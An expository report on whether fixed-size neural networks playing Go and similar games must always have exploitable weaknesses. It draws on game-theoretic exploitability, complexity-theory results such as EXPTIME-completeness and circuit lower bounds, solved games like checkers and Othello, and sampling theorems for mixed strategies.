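# Arguments that finite function approximators always leave exploitable gaps in vast games

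## What an exploitable gap is and what the three arguments claim

Computer programs play Go, chess and many other board games better than any person. The strongest Go programs rely on a neural network, which is a kind of function approximator. A function approximator is a model with a fixed number of adjustable parameters, used here in place of a table with one entry per position. Nobody could write out that table, because the standard 19×19 Go board allows about 2 × 10^170 legal positions and the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. The network has to handle nearly all of those positions by generalising from the few in its training data.

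There are three well-known arguments that such a network must always have weaknesses that some opponent can use to win, however well it does against everyone else. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a concrete case, in which programs built solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, succeeded. Whether the arguments are right depends a good deal on what counts as a weakness, and game theory provides an exact measure of that.

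### Best responses and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. If the players take turns, the possible courses of play form a tree. Its root is the starting position, each branch is a legal move to a new position, and each leaf is a finished game with a result. Perfect play can be found by working backwards from the leaves and choosing, in every position, the move that guarantees the best result. The result when both sides play perfectly is the value of the game. This method is impractical for Go because the tree is too large. The computer scientist Victor Allis estimated its size at about 10^360, based on expert games of about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each.

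A policy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, in every position. Once one player's policy is fixed, the opponent's best response is the strategy that does as well as possible against it. The policy's exploitability is how much it loses against that best response, compared with the value that perfect play guarantees. Write V for the value of the game to the player, and v(π, σ) for what policy π earns on average against an opponent's strategy σ. Then:

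exploitability(π) = V − (minimum over all σ of v(π, σ))

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a draw scores 0, so V is 0. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, and so averages 0.25 per round. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors would average -0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who mixes the three equally has an exploitability of 0, and one who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. Always playing paper also has an exploitability of 1, so the best response to one particular policy can be a very poor strategy in general.

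How much a player can lose depends on the game's payoffs as well as the player's habits. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which paper's win over rock pays 3 and the other wins pay 1. Perfect play in this version is scissors three-fifths of the time and rock and paper one-fifth each. The equal mix now loses two thirds of a point per round, on average, to an opponent who always plays paper. Abe and colleagues define the exploitability of a pair of strategies, one per player, as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. The sum is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

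### How a Go program learns, and how big it is

Programs in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero combine a network, a tree search and self-play. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning, as *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes for KataGo. The search then reads ahead in steps. Each step moves down the part of the tree already examined, always taking the move with the highest value of Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N). Here Q is the average result found behind that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of earlier steps that went through it, ΣN is the sum of N over all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Early on this formula picks moves to which the network gives a high probability, and later it picks moves that have turned out well. When a step reaches a new position,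 the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages above it. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, ran 1,600 of these steps, which Go programmers call visits, and then played the move with the most visits, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In self-play the program uses this search to play against itself, and training on those games pushes the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimate of winning towards the actual result. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator calls this a feedback loop, in which the search plays better than the network alone, the network learns to predict the search's play, and the next search starts from a better network.

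Search adds a lot to KataGo's strength. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that a version from about 2022, playing without any search on an online Go server, was roughly as strong as a top-100 European player. With enough search visits, the same kind of network is superhuman.

Self-play is not generally guaranteed to reach perfect play. In the lopsided rock-paper-scissors game, Abe and colleagues study two learners that keep shifting towards whatever currently earns more, and the pair circles the equilibrium without settling there. A small correction that keeps pulling each learner towards a reference strategy makes them settle close to the equilibrium. Go differs in that players move in turn and see everything, so perfect play needs no randomness. The example still shows that training against itself for a very long time does not guarantee that a player is unexploitable.

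The strongest network on KataGo's public training site in late 2026 is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with 11 blocks and a width of 768. A transformer block usually has about 12 times the square of its width in parameters, so the whole network has an estimated 78 million. An older KataGo design with 18 blocks has 22 million, according to hzyhhzy in *Recent Releases of katagomo*, a set of KataGo-type networks for other board games. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, which is more than 10^162 for every parameter in the transformer. Volunteers have contributed 106 million self-play games to the current training run, yielding 5.4 billion rows of data. Even if every row held a different position, the data would cover fewer than one in 10^160 legal positions.

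### Why one losing line is enough

Go is deterministic and usually has no draws, because White's compensation for moving second includes half a point. Perfect play therefore wins for one of the two colours. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Suppose a program plays the winning colour and always answers the same moves in the same way. If it wins whatever the opponent does, its exploitability is 0. If even one sequence of moves beats it, the opponent can replay that sequence and win every game, so the program's exploitability is 2, the maximum. A player who resigns on the first move also has an exploitability of 2, so by this measure a champion with a single losing line is as bad as that player.

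In practice the measure is only nearly all-or-nothing. Many programs choose moves with some randomness, so a line that beats the program in one game may not beat it in every game. If the opponent's best line wins 30% of the time, the program still averages 0.4 and its exploitability is 0.6. Games with draws also allow a value in between. A program playing the colour that loses under perfect play cannot be exploitable, since perfect play already gives it the worst result.

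Nobody knows which colour that is on the full board. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that rigorous solutions stop at 5×5 or possibly 5×6. Even the 9×9 opening book he built with a specially trained network has many side lines with an estimated chance of winning of around 70%, whereas a solved position would have an exact result. So no one can calculate the exploitability of a Go program. Researchers can, however, freeze the program (the victim) and train a second one (the adversary) to beat it. The adversary is an approximate best response, and its success gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. This bound can be very high. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports an adversary that won all of 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, by attacking large circular groups of stones.

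Ratings and match records measure how well a program does against the opponents it has played, while exploitability concerns the worst possible opponent. KataGo's site rates its networks by playing them against each other, over two million games so far, and warns that the ratings may be mildly inflated because the networks meet only other KataGo networks. It estimates that each doubling of speed adds somewhere around 150 to 250 Elo points, which means winning roughly 70% to 80% of games against the slower version. The faster version could still lose to the same line of play. The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against top-30 professionals, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* calculates that such a record supports, with 95% confidence, a win rate of at least 83% against players of that kind, but the worst possible opponent may play unlike any professional.

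### Four readings of "always leaves gaps"

The claim that a network always leaves gaps can mean any of the following, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. In some legal position, the network's policy chooses a move that worsens its result.
2. An opponent can force such a position from the start of the game, and win because of it.
3. An opponent can find out how to do so at an affordable cost.
4. This remains true however much computing power the network's builders spend.

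Each statement includes the ones above it. None of them follows from the ones above it, and the differences are large.

In this report, a gap is a set of positions that an opponent can bring about and in which a policy errs. Errors in positions that no opponent can bring about do not count. For example, a tic-tac-toe program might always take the centre when it moves first. In many of the game's 5,478 legal positions, the first player does not hold the centre. The program could blunder in all of them, and those blunders would never lose it a game in which it moves first. Game theorists therefore distinguish a weak solution, which is perfect from the starting position, from a strong solution, which is perfect from every legal position.

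A gap can also exist without anyone being able to find it. A Go program could play perfectly unless the opponent's first 30 moves match one secret sequence, in which case it resigns. Its exploitability would be maximal, but with about 250 choices per move, an opponent who guesses has about one chance in 10^72 of hitting the sequence, and learns almost nothing from a loss about where to look next. Real networks have no such deliberately hidden trigger, and their mistakes may come in clusters that a search can find. How hard a gap is to find therefore depends on how the errors are arranged, which exploitability does not measure.

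Finally, a practical attack on one program doesn't show that its successors will also be vulnerable. The builders can enlarge the network, run self-play for longer, add training positions like those the attack used, or allow more visits per move. Taken literally, "however much" is too strong for any program that searches, because searching the entire tree would produce perfect play no matter how bad the network was. The version worth arguing about covers any amount of computing that someone could actually use, and it requires that attacks stay practical as the defender uses more.

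### The three arguments

The capacity argument is that a network with a fixed number of parameters, each stored with limited precision, can express only a tiny share of the policies that a game like Go allows. It therefore cannot have the right move for every position, and capacity used for one part of the game is unavailable for another. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* may illustrate this tradeoff. After several months of extra training on 9×9 games, it is much stronger on that board than KataGo's main networks, which have to handle many board sizes, although the extra training alone could explain the gain.

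The coverage argument concerns the extent to which the training data include positions that other strategies would reach. Self-play mostly produces positions that the program reaches against a copy of itself with the same habits. If an opponent steers the game elsewhere, the network has to extrapolate from more ordinary positions. Wu thinks that a network can be right about most rare shapes and still have what he calls "needle-in-a-haystack weaknesses".

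The geometric argument treats a board position, which the network receives as a long list of numbers, as a point in a space with very many dimensions. In many such spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny, a property called concentration of measure. If the set of inputs that the network gets wrong is not tiny, then a slight change can turn almost any input into one that the network gets wrong, called an adversarial example.

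## Proofs about how much of a game a network of fixed size can hold

The capacity argument has two rigorous versions. One counts the functions a network can express, and the other measures how much computation it takes to tell won positions from lost ones. The counting version is easy to prove but fails for Go, while the computational version fits Go better but depends on an unproven conjecture.

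### Counting functions

A network with p parameters of b bits each has 2^(pb) possible settings, so it can express at most 2^(pb) different functions. The N positions of a game can each be marked as won or lost for the player to move, which gives 2^N possible markings. If pb is smaller than N, the network cannot express some of these markings, however it is trained.

For tic-tac-toe, which has 5,478 legal positions, a network needs at least 343 16-bit parameters to be able to express every marking. A Go network with 10^8 16-bit parameters would be slightly larger than KataGo's current best. It would hold 1.6 × 10^9 bits, or 200 megabytes, while Go has 2 × 10^170 positions. The network could therefore express at most 2^(1.6 × 10^9) of the 2^(2 × 10^170) markings. A bigger network would hardly help, because there are far more positions than atoms available to store its parameters.

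Allowing some mistakes doesn't help either. Suppose each position is marked by a coin toss. Any one function will then agree with about half of the marks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it agrees with more than a share ½ + ε of them is at most e^(−2ε²N). Multiplying this by 2^(pb) bounds the chance that any setting of the network does that well. With the figures for Go, this chance is negligible once ε reaches 2 × 10^-81. So for almost every marking, even the best setting is no more accurate than guessing, to about 80 decimal places.

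In some games this would be enough to prove that the network can be exploited. In one such game, the opponent names a number between 1 and 10^170, and the program must answer yes or no according to a fixed list of answers chosen by coin toss. The 200-megabyte network would get about half of the numbers wrong, and the opponent could name any of those in a single move. But the list is part of the rules, and it is too long for anyone to write down.

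### A short description of an enormous table

The rules of Go fit on a page, and the procedure that defines perfect play, working backwards from finished games, takes a few more lines. Together they determine the mark of every position, so a short program could in principle print the whole table. Go's true marking is therefore very far from random. Its description is much shorter than the network's file, and counting gives no reason to think the network cannot express it.

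The game of Nim illustrates the problem with counting. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 57 piles of up to 1,023 objects each, Nim has about 4 × 10^171 positions, which is more than Go. In 1901 the mathematician Charles Bouton proved that a simple rule covers all of them. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move is losing exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. A circuit of 569 logic gates can check this, and a network with a few thousand parameters can imitate the circuit. That network judges every position correctly, even though almost all ways to mark Nim's positions as won or lost are beyond networks of its size.

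Go has no known shortcut of this kind. The short program that prints Go's table has to work through about 10^170 positions. A network of 10^8 parameters that uses each one once at every point of the board performs about 7 × 10^10 additions and multiplications. To judge every position correctly, it would have to compress the calculation by a factor of more than 10^159. Computation is the scarce resource, so the capacity argument is better stated as the claim that no such compression exists.

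### Games on boards of every size

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, has no direct way to express this claim about a 19×19 board. The board has a fixed number of positions, so a lookup table can answer any question about it in a fixed amount of time, which counts as easy in complexity theory. Theorists instead let the board grow and study how the work grows with it. In generalized Go or chess, the board is n-by-n, with correspondingly more pieces in chess, and the problem is to decide whether the player to move can win from a given position.

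A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of the input's size in steps. EXPTIME allows exponential time, or 2 raised to such a power. PSPACE limits memory to a polynomial amount but allows any running time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in the class.

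Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete if no 50-move rule cuts games short. In 1983, J. M. Robson proved the same for Go with the Japanese ko rule. Stefan Reisch showed in 1981 that Hex, in which two players fill cells and each tries to join a pair of opposite sides, is PSPACE-complete.

The difference comes from how long games can last. A stone in Hex stays where it is, so the game ends within n² moves, and a program can search the tree one line at a time, storing only the current line. In Go, captured stones are removed, and their points can be played on again. The Japanese ko rule forbids retaking a single stone immediately but permits longer cycles, so a game can go on for exponentially many moves. Some other rule sets forbid repeating any earlier whole-board position. Nobody knows how hard generalized Go is under those rules,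 and it could lie anywhere between PSPACE and the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

For the EXPTIME-complete games, part of the capacity argument is a theorem. By the time hierarchy theorem, algorithms can solve more problems when given more time, and in particular P and EXPTIME differ. The proof uses a program, D, that takes the text of any program as input. D runs that program on the same text for up to 2^n steps, where n is the length of the text, and then gives the opposite answer. D takes only exponential time. Suppose that some polynomial-time program always gave the same answer as D. Blank comments can be added to its text until 2^n exceeds its running time. D then has enough steps to run the program to the end and give the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree.

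It follows that no polynomial-time program judges every position of generalized chess, or of Go with Japanese ko, correctly. This covers a good deal more than a bare network:

- A single network that applies the same parameters to boards of every size must misjudge some positions, if its running time grows only polynomially.
- Adding search does not cure this, if the number of visits also grows only polynomially.
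- Nor does training. A program could read n, train a new network by self-play from a fixed random seed for a polynomial number of steps, and then judge the position. That is still one polynomial-time program.

In each case the mistakes occur on infinitely many board sizes, since a finite number of them could go into a table of corrections.

### When every board size has its own network

The time hierarchy theorem leaves open the possibility that each board size has its own modest-sized network that judges every position correctly, but whose parameters would take exponential time or longer to find. According to the capacity argument, no such parameters exist.

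The matching class is P/poly, which contains the problems that a circuit with a polynomial number of logic gates can solve at each input size. The circuits for different sizes can be unrelated, and nobody needs to know how to find them. Networks and circuits are interchangeable here because a circuit can do a network's arithmetic with a moderate number of gates per operation, and an artificial neuron can act as an AND, OR or NOT gate. If every board size had a polynomial-size network that judged all positions correctly, generalized chess would be in P/poly, and so would all of EXPTIME, because generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete.

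Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published a theorem in 1980, which they credited to Albert Meyer, that shows how strange it would be for these small networks to exist. If they did, there would also be small networks that label each chess position as won, lost or drawn and give the number of moves left in the won and lost ones, because computing those labels is also in EXPTIME. Such a network could be tested one position at a time, and each test is quick. A position labelled as won in five moves must have a move to one labelled as lost in four, a lost position must have only moves to won ones, and so on. So the claim that White wins from a certain position reduces to the much simpler claim that some small network labels that position as a win for White and gives every position a label that fits the labels one move later.

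Problems of the form "there is a short x such that, for every short y, a quick test succeeds" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Higher levels add further alternations of "there is" and "for every". All of these levels lie inside EXPTIME, so if every EXPTIME problem were in the second level, every problem in the higher levels would be too. A game with any fixed number of turns, in which each turn consists of choosing a long string of bits, would then be no harder than a game with two turns. Most complexity theorists think this collapse is very unlikely, but no one has proved it impossible.

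A proof that P = NP, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, would also prove this version of the capacity argument. If P = NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy equals P. Small perfect networks for chess would then put EXPTIME inside P, contradicting the time hierarchy theorem. Such networks can therefore exist only if P ≠ NP.

Small perfect networks for Hex would also collapse the polynomial hierarchy. But the argument for Hex has no unconditional part, because nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ, so a polynomial-time algorithm for generalized Hex remains logically possible.

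### The missing proof

The capacity argument therefore needs a proof that EXPTIME is not contained in P/poly. AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory during the autumn of 2026, but no proof of this statement had appeared by early December.

In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) noted in *Podcast about the Topic* that the list did not include a proof that NEXP is outside P/poly. NEXP consists of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It contains EXPTIME, so a proof that EXPTIME is outside P/poly would have settled NEXP too. The nearest class proved to be outside P/poly is MAEXP, a larger class in which the exponential-time checker may also use random numbers. Harry Buhrman, Lance Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf proved this in 1998, according to the open-problem page *MAEXP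 Circuit Lower Bounds, Karp-Lipton Collapses*.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in an n-by-n table of numbers. Anthropic's proof shows that circuits built from addition and multiplication need at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) gates, for some constant c, to compute the permanent. This number eventually exceeds any power of n. But a network that runs on a computer works with bits, and circuits that work with bits may be far more powerful than algebraic ones. The result therefore does not imply the corresponding separation for ordinary circuits, as Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026).

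Progress on ordinary circuits has been much slower. Claude Shannon used a counting argument in 1949 to show that almost every yes-or-no function of n bits needs about 2^n/n gates. Yet for natural problems that are easy to state and solve, researchers could prove only that the number of gates grows in proportion to the length of the input. Two outside researchers spotted the first better bound in a paper that an OpenAI model wrote about matrix multiplication, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. To check whether all the items in a list of N bits are different, a circuit needs a number of gates that grows at least as fast as N(log N)^η for some η above zero, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), which extended the computer-checked proof to ordinary circuits. To put a problem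 outside P/poly, a bound would have to outgrow every fixed power of N.

For any fixed k, an exponential-time algorithm can run through all the circuits with at most n^k gates and choose its answers so that it disagrees with each one on some input. So for every k, EXPTIME contains a problem that needs more than n^k gates. But the problem is different for each k, and the larger k is, the larger the chess board needed to represent it. Relative to the size of that board, the bound may be trivial.

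*From Gödel incompleteness to the consistency of circuit lower bounds* (Atserias and Müller, 2026) showed that a certain weak theory of arithmetic is consistent with EXPTIME lying outside P/poly. Nobody can therefore use that theory to prove that small perfect networks for generalized chess exist. Such networks might still exist, and a stronger theory might prove that they do.

Experts disagree about how soon major separations such as P ≠ NP will be proved. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow says he does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by people or machines, partly because it would have to show that every possible set of neural network weights fails, along with every other efficient algorithm. Aaronson takes seriously the possibility that a proof will come soon. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not be quite enough for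 the capacity argument, which would follow from the stronger statement that NP has no polynomial-size circuits.

Beliefs about which problems are hard can also be wrong. In late October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about 3SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions. The conjecture required time exponential in n. The new algorithm takes roughly e^(n/√(log n)) steps, which is still far from polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that VP ≠ VNP raised it back to 96%. The collapse that small perfect networks would cause seems similarly unlikely, but this is unproven.

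### From growing boards to a 19×19 board

Even a full proof would not settle how large a network the standard board requires, because these theorems describe growth and leave the constants open. Suppose the smallest perfect network for an n-by-n board needed 1.01^(n²) parameters, which is exponential growth. A 100×100 board would need about 10^43 parameters, but a 19×19 board would need only 36. If the requirement were instead n^50, which is polynomial and so counts as small, a 19×19 board would need about 10^64. Neither formula is a serious estimate for Go, but they show that the class a game belongs to does not determine how large a network it takes to play on one particular board.

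The theorems also concern judging positions, whereas a gap concerns choosing moves. In Hex, a policy that always finds a winning move when there is one can also be used to judge positions. It plays both sides to the end, in at most n² moves, and the side that wins was winning at the start. In generalized chess and Go, such a game could take exponentially many moves, so a small policy that always moves correctly would not immediately give a small network that always judges correctly.

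The theorems also don't limit how rare the mistakes are. If EXPTIME is not contained in P/poly, then networks of any given polynomial size make mistakes on infinitely many board sizes, but one misjudged position on each of those boards would satisfy the theorem. This guarantee is close to the weakest of the four readings of "always leaves gaps", which is that a policy errs in some legal position.

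The hardness proofs also rely on specially constructed positions. To show that a game is EXPTIME-complete, a theorist arranges the pieces so that play imitates the steps of an arbitrary computation. The proof doesn't have to show that an opponent could force such an arrangement from the start of a game against a player trying to avoid it. There is only one starting position for each n, and a network can store its correct result in one or two bits. To win or draw from there, a player needs only a weak solution, which may cover a tiny part of the whole tree.

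## Small strategies that no opponent can beat

A very small policy can have an exploitability of zero even in an enormous game. In Nim, the rule for judging whether a position is won also gives a winning move whenever one exists. When the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, the nim-sum has a 1 in each column with an odd number of ones and a 0 in every other column. To win, the player always moves to a position whose nim-sum is zero.

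For example, suppose the piles hold 3, 7 and 10 objects:

| Pile | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The player picks a pile with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flips its digits in every odd column. Here that is the pile of 10, so 1010 becomes 0100, and the player takes six objects and leaves four. This always makes the pile smaller, because its leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0. The piles are now 3, 7 and 4, which have a nim-sum of zero. Any reply changes exactly one pile and so makes at least one column odd, and the player can then make every column even again. An empty table also has a nim-sum of zero, so the opponent can never take the last object.

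A few lines of code can apply this rule to any number of piles of any size and beat every opponent from every winning position.

### Solving a game from the starting position

Nim's rule is a strong solution, meaning that it gives perfect play from every position. A weak solution only has to give perfect play from the starting position, which is enough for an exploitability of zero. An ultra-weak solution establishes the result of perfect play without giving a strategy. For example, the first player can win Hex on a board of any size, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards.

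A weak solution can be much smaller than a strong one. Suppose every position offers b moves and the game lasts d moves, so the full tree has b^d lines of play. A strategy for one player needs only one move on each of that player's turns, but it must cover all b replies on each of the opponent's turns. The opponent has about d/2 turns, so the strategy covers about b^(d/2) lines. If b is 10 and d is 8, that is 10,000 lines instead of 100 million.

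Savings of this kind made it possible to solve checkers. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and built a program that never loses with either colour. They first worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of all 3.9 × 10^13 positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forwards from the start until every line of play that mattered reached this database. The forward search examined about 10^14 of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions, or one in five million.

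The program stores even less than that. Its proof tree has about 10^7 positions, and the compressed database takes up 237 gigabytes. When a game goes past the end of the stored tree, the program searches for about two minutes to connect the position to the database. The tree doesn't always show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake, but this doesn't affect exploitability, which depends only on what the program itself can lose.

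Sixteen years later, Takizawa (2023) found in *Othello is Solved* that Othello is also a draw, after searching about 1.5 × 10^18 of roughly 10^28 positions. The resulting player looks up its moves in a table while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses an existing Othello program that can search to the end of the game.

### Why Go is still too big for a table

Halving the exponent doesn't help much in Go. It reduces Allis's estimate of 10^360 for the game tree to 10^180, which is still more than the number of legal positions, since many lines of play pass through the same positions. A better starting point is the number of legal positions, roughly 2 × 10^170, which Tromp counted exactly in *The Number of Legal Go Positions*. Taking the square root leaves about 1.4 × 10^85 positions, or more than 100,000 for every atom in the observable universe.

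Even this is probably optimistic. In both checkers and Othello, the exponent of the number of positions fell by only about a third, from 20.7 to 14 and from 28 to 18. The same proportional reductions in Go would leave between 10^110 and 10^115 positions.

A table the size of a network could cover only the opponent's first three moves. Naming a point on the board takes 9 bits, so a 200-megabyte file has room for about 180 million moves. With 250 possible replies each time, the opponent's first three moves give about 16 million lines, and the first four give about 4 billion.

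If a small unbeatable policy for Go exists, it must therefore replace most of the table with calculation, as Nim's rule does. Some questions about Go have shortcuts of this kind. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) describes a way to count the legal positions without listing them. Its running time on an n-by-n board grows at most roughly as 5.4^n, while the number of possible arrangements of stones, legal or not, is 3^(n²). Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for choosing the right move.

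### Short lists of strategies

In games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, good play usually requires randomness, and storing the probabilities takes extra space. A pure strategy is a complete plan with no randomness, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy. The computer scientist Richard Lipton points out in *When Min-Max is Wrong* (2009) that no one can write down a mixed strategy in full for a game with 10^100 pure strategies.

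A short list turns out to be nearly as good. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, consider a player who lists k pure strategies, possibly with repeats, and picks one uniformly at random. If the opponent has c pure strategies, then some list guarantees the player the value of the game, to within ε times the range of the payoffs, as long as

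k ≥ ln(c) / (2ε²)

The proof draws the list at random from a perfect mixed strategy. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and fix one of the opponent's pure strategies. The player's average payoff against it, over the k entries on the list, should be close to what the perfect strategy earns. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average falls short of the game's value by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). The expected number of opposing pure strategies that cause such a shortfall is therefore at most c · e^(−2kε²). When k is larger than ln(c)/(2ε²), this number is below 1, so for at least one possible list there is no such strategy. Opponents who randomise can't do better, because some pure strategy is always a best response to a fixed mixed strategy.

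If the opponent has a million options and ε is 0.05, a list of 2,764 pure strategies is enough. With 10^100 options, 46,052 are enough. Lists can't generally be much shorter than this. In a comment on Lipton's post, Young notes that for large random tables of wins and losses, any near-optimal strategy needs a number of pure strategies proportional to the logarithm of the number of options, divided by ε².

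The theorem is much less helpful when a game has many situations to plan for. Suppose the opponent holds one of 1,000 possible hands of cards and must either bet or fold. A pure strategy says what to do with each hand, so the opponent has 2^1000 of them, and with ε at 0.05 the theorem gives a list of 138,630 plans. The length of the list grows with the logarithm of the number of pure strategies, which is proportional to the number of hands. If the player also has 1,000 possible hands, each plan has 1,000 entries and the whole list has nearly 140 million, whereas a table with one betting probability per hand has 1,000.

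In Go, the opponent's plan would cover 2 × 10^170 positions with up to hundreds of moves in each, so the list would need more than 10^173 plans, each a table for the whole game. Perfect play in Go requires no randomness, so a single pure strategy could replace the list, but the problem of storing that strategy would remain.

The theorem does give a useful result for Go if the opponents are limited too. Suppose each player picks a network with 10^8 16-bit parameters, and they toss a coin for colours and play without search. There are at most 2^(1.6 × 10^9) such networks. The game is symmetric and has no draws, so its value is a 50% chance of winning. With ε at 0.05, there is a list of about 2.2 × 10^11 networks such that, if a player draws one at random for each game, no network of that size wins more than 55% of the time against that player. The list would take up 44 exabytes (44 billion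 gigabytes), which is tiny compared with a table for Go. A larger network, or one that searches, might still win every game.

### Fitting the list into one network

A single large network can approximate such a list. In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) place K small networks inside a bigger one whose input is a random number between 0 and 1. Each small network handles one of K equal slices of that range, so drawing the random number picks a small network from the list. The match is approximate because a network's output can't jump at the boundaries between slices, but the error can be small.

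The cost comes from the length of the list. If the opponents have q parameters each, the sampling argument calls for a number of small networks roughly proportional to q. Each of those also has q parameters, so the big network needs about q² in total. Turned around, this means that a network with p parameters gets a guarantee only against opponents with around √p. The bound in the paper is

q ≈ (ε/2D) · √(p / ln(4LR√p/ε)) − 6

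where D is the range of the payoffs, R limits the size of any parameter, and L limits how sharply the payoff can change as the parameters change. For p = 10^8, ε = 0.05, D = 1, R = 100 and a generous L = 1, q comes to about 53. So this theorem protects a network with 100 million parameters against opponents with about 50. Real networks may do much better than the bound, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

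The theorem also doesn't cover Go networks. For players who randomise, the proof requires the network's only input to be a single random number, so the network can't respond to a board. Such a network can play Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields and each battlefield goes to whoever sent more. Gidel and colleagues trained small networks on a smoothed version with three battlefields, using 16 random numbers as input. Over 40 runs, an approximate best response could gain less against the networks as training went on. In this game, ordinary training did move towards a strategy that is hard to exploit, although a game with three battlefields is very small.

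### Opponents with more memory

In some repeated games, the defender does far better than a square root. The players in these results are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. A machine's current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move determine its next state. Two automata play the same small game repeatedly, and the payoff is the long-run average. A standard example is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

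Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, published in a journal in 1993, asks how many states an opponent needs to exploit a player who has n. Both players may choose their automaton at random. Let Q(n) be the opponent's number of states, with Q(n) at least n:

- If ln Q(n) / n tends to zero as n grows, the value of the repeated game tends to the value of a single round. The opponent's advantage disappears in the limit, even with n² or n^100 states.
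- If Q(n) is at least about e^(c·n·ln n), for some constant c, the opponent can do as well as if the player had to reveal each move in advance. In matching pennies, the player then loses almost every round.

To defend, the smaller player draws n random moves and repeats them forever. From any one starting state, the opponent's automaton can predict only an exponentially small share of these sequences well. The share it can predict well from at least one state is at most that share times the number of states, which is still small unless the automaton has exponentially many states. The attack is more laborious, since the larger automaton has to guess which machine it faces, play perfectly against that machine, and move on to the next guess when a loss proves it wrong.

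Later work put the threshold for matching pennies at about 2^n states. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) showed that one automaton with 2^n states, times some power of n, can beat every n-state automaton in all but finitely many rounds, and that no automaton with substantially fewer than 2^n states can do this. The change is gradual, however. According to *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008), an opponent with about 1.999^n states already wins nearly every round when n is large. For n = 100, the threshold is still around 10^30 states.

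I would be wrong to apply this protection to a fixed Go program, because it depends on secrecy.

An attacker who knows which automaton the defender drew needs only n states, enough to run a copy of it and read off its next move. Makarov shows that n² states are enough even when the attacker doesn't know the automaton's starting state. Researchers who freeze a Go program and train an adversary against it are in a similar position, since they can play the same program as often as they like.

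The two settings are also hard for different reasons. Perfect play in matching pennies is a fair coin toss, and an automaton needs its states only to imitate randomness. In Go, the hard part is working out which moves are good.

### From existence to training

No one has proved or disproved that a 200-megabyte policy with zero exploitability exists for Go. If one does exist, finding it is a separate and possibly much harder problem.

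*On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2008) studies this problem for games in which a circuit computes the payoff for any pair of strategies. Computing the exact value of such a game is at least as hard as every problem in EXPTIME, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general. Near-optimal strategies are easier to find. The paper gives a randomised algorithm that constructs them in polynomial time if it can get instant answers to NP problems. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that works without those answers.

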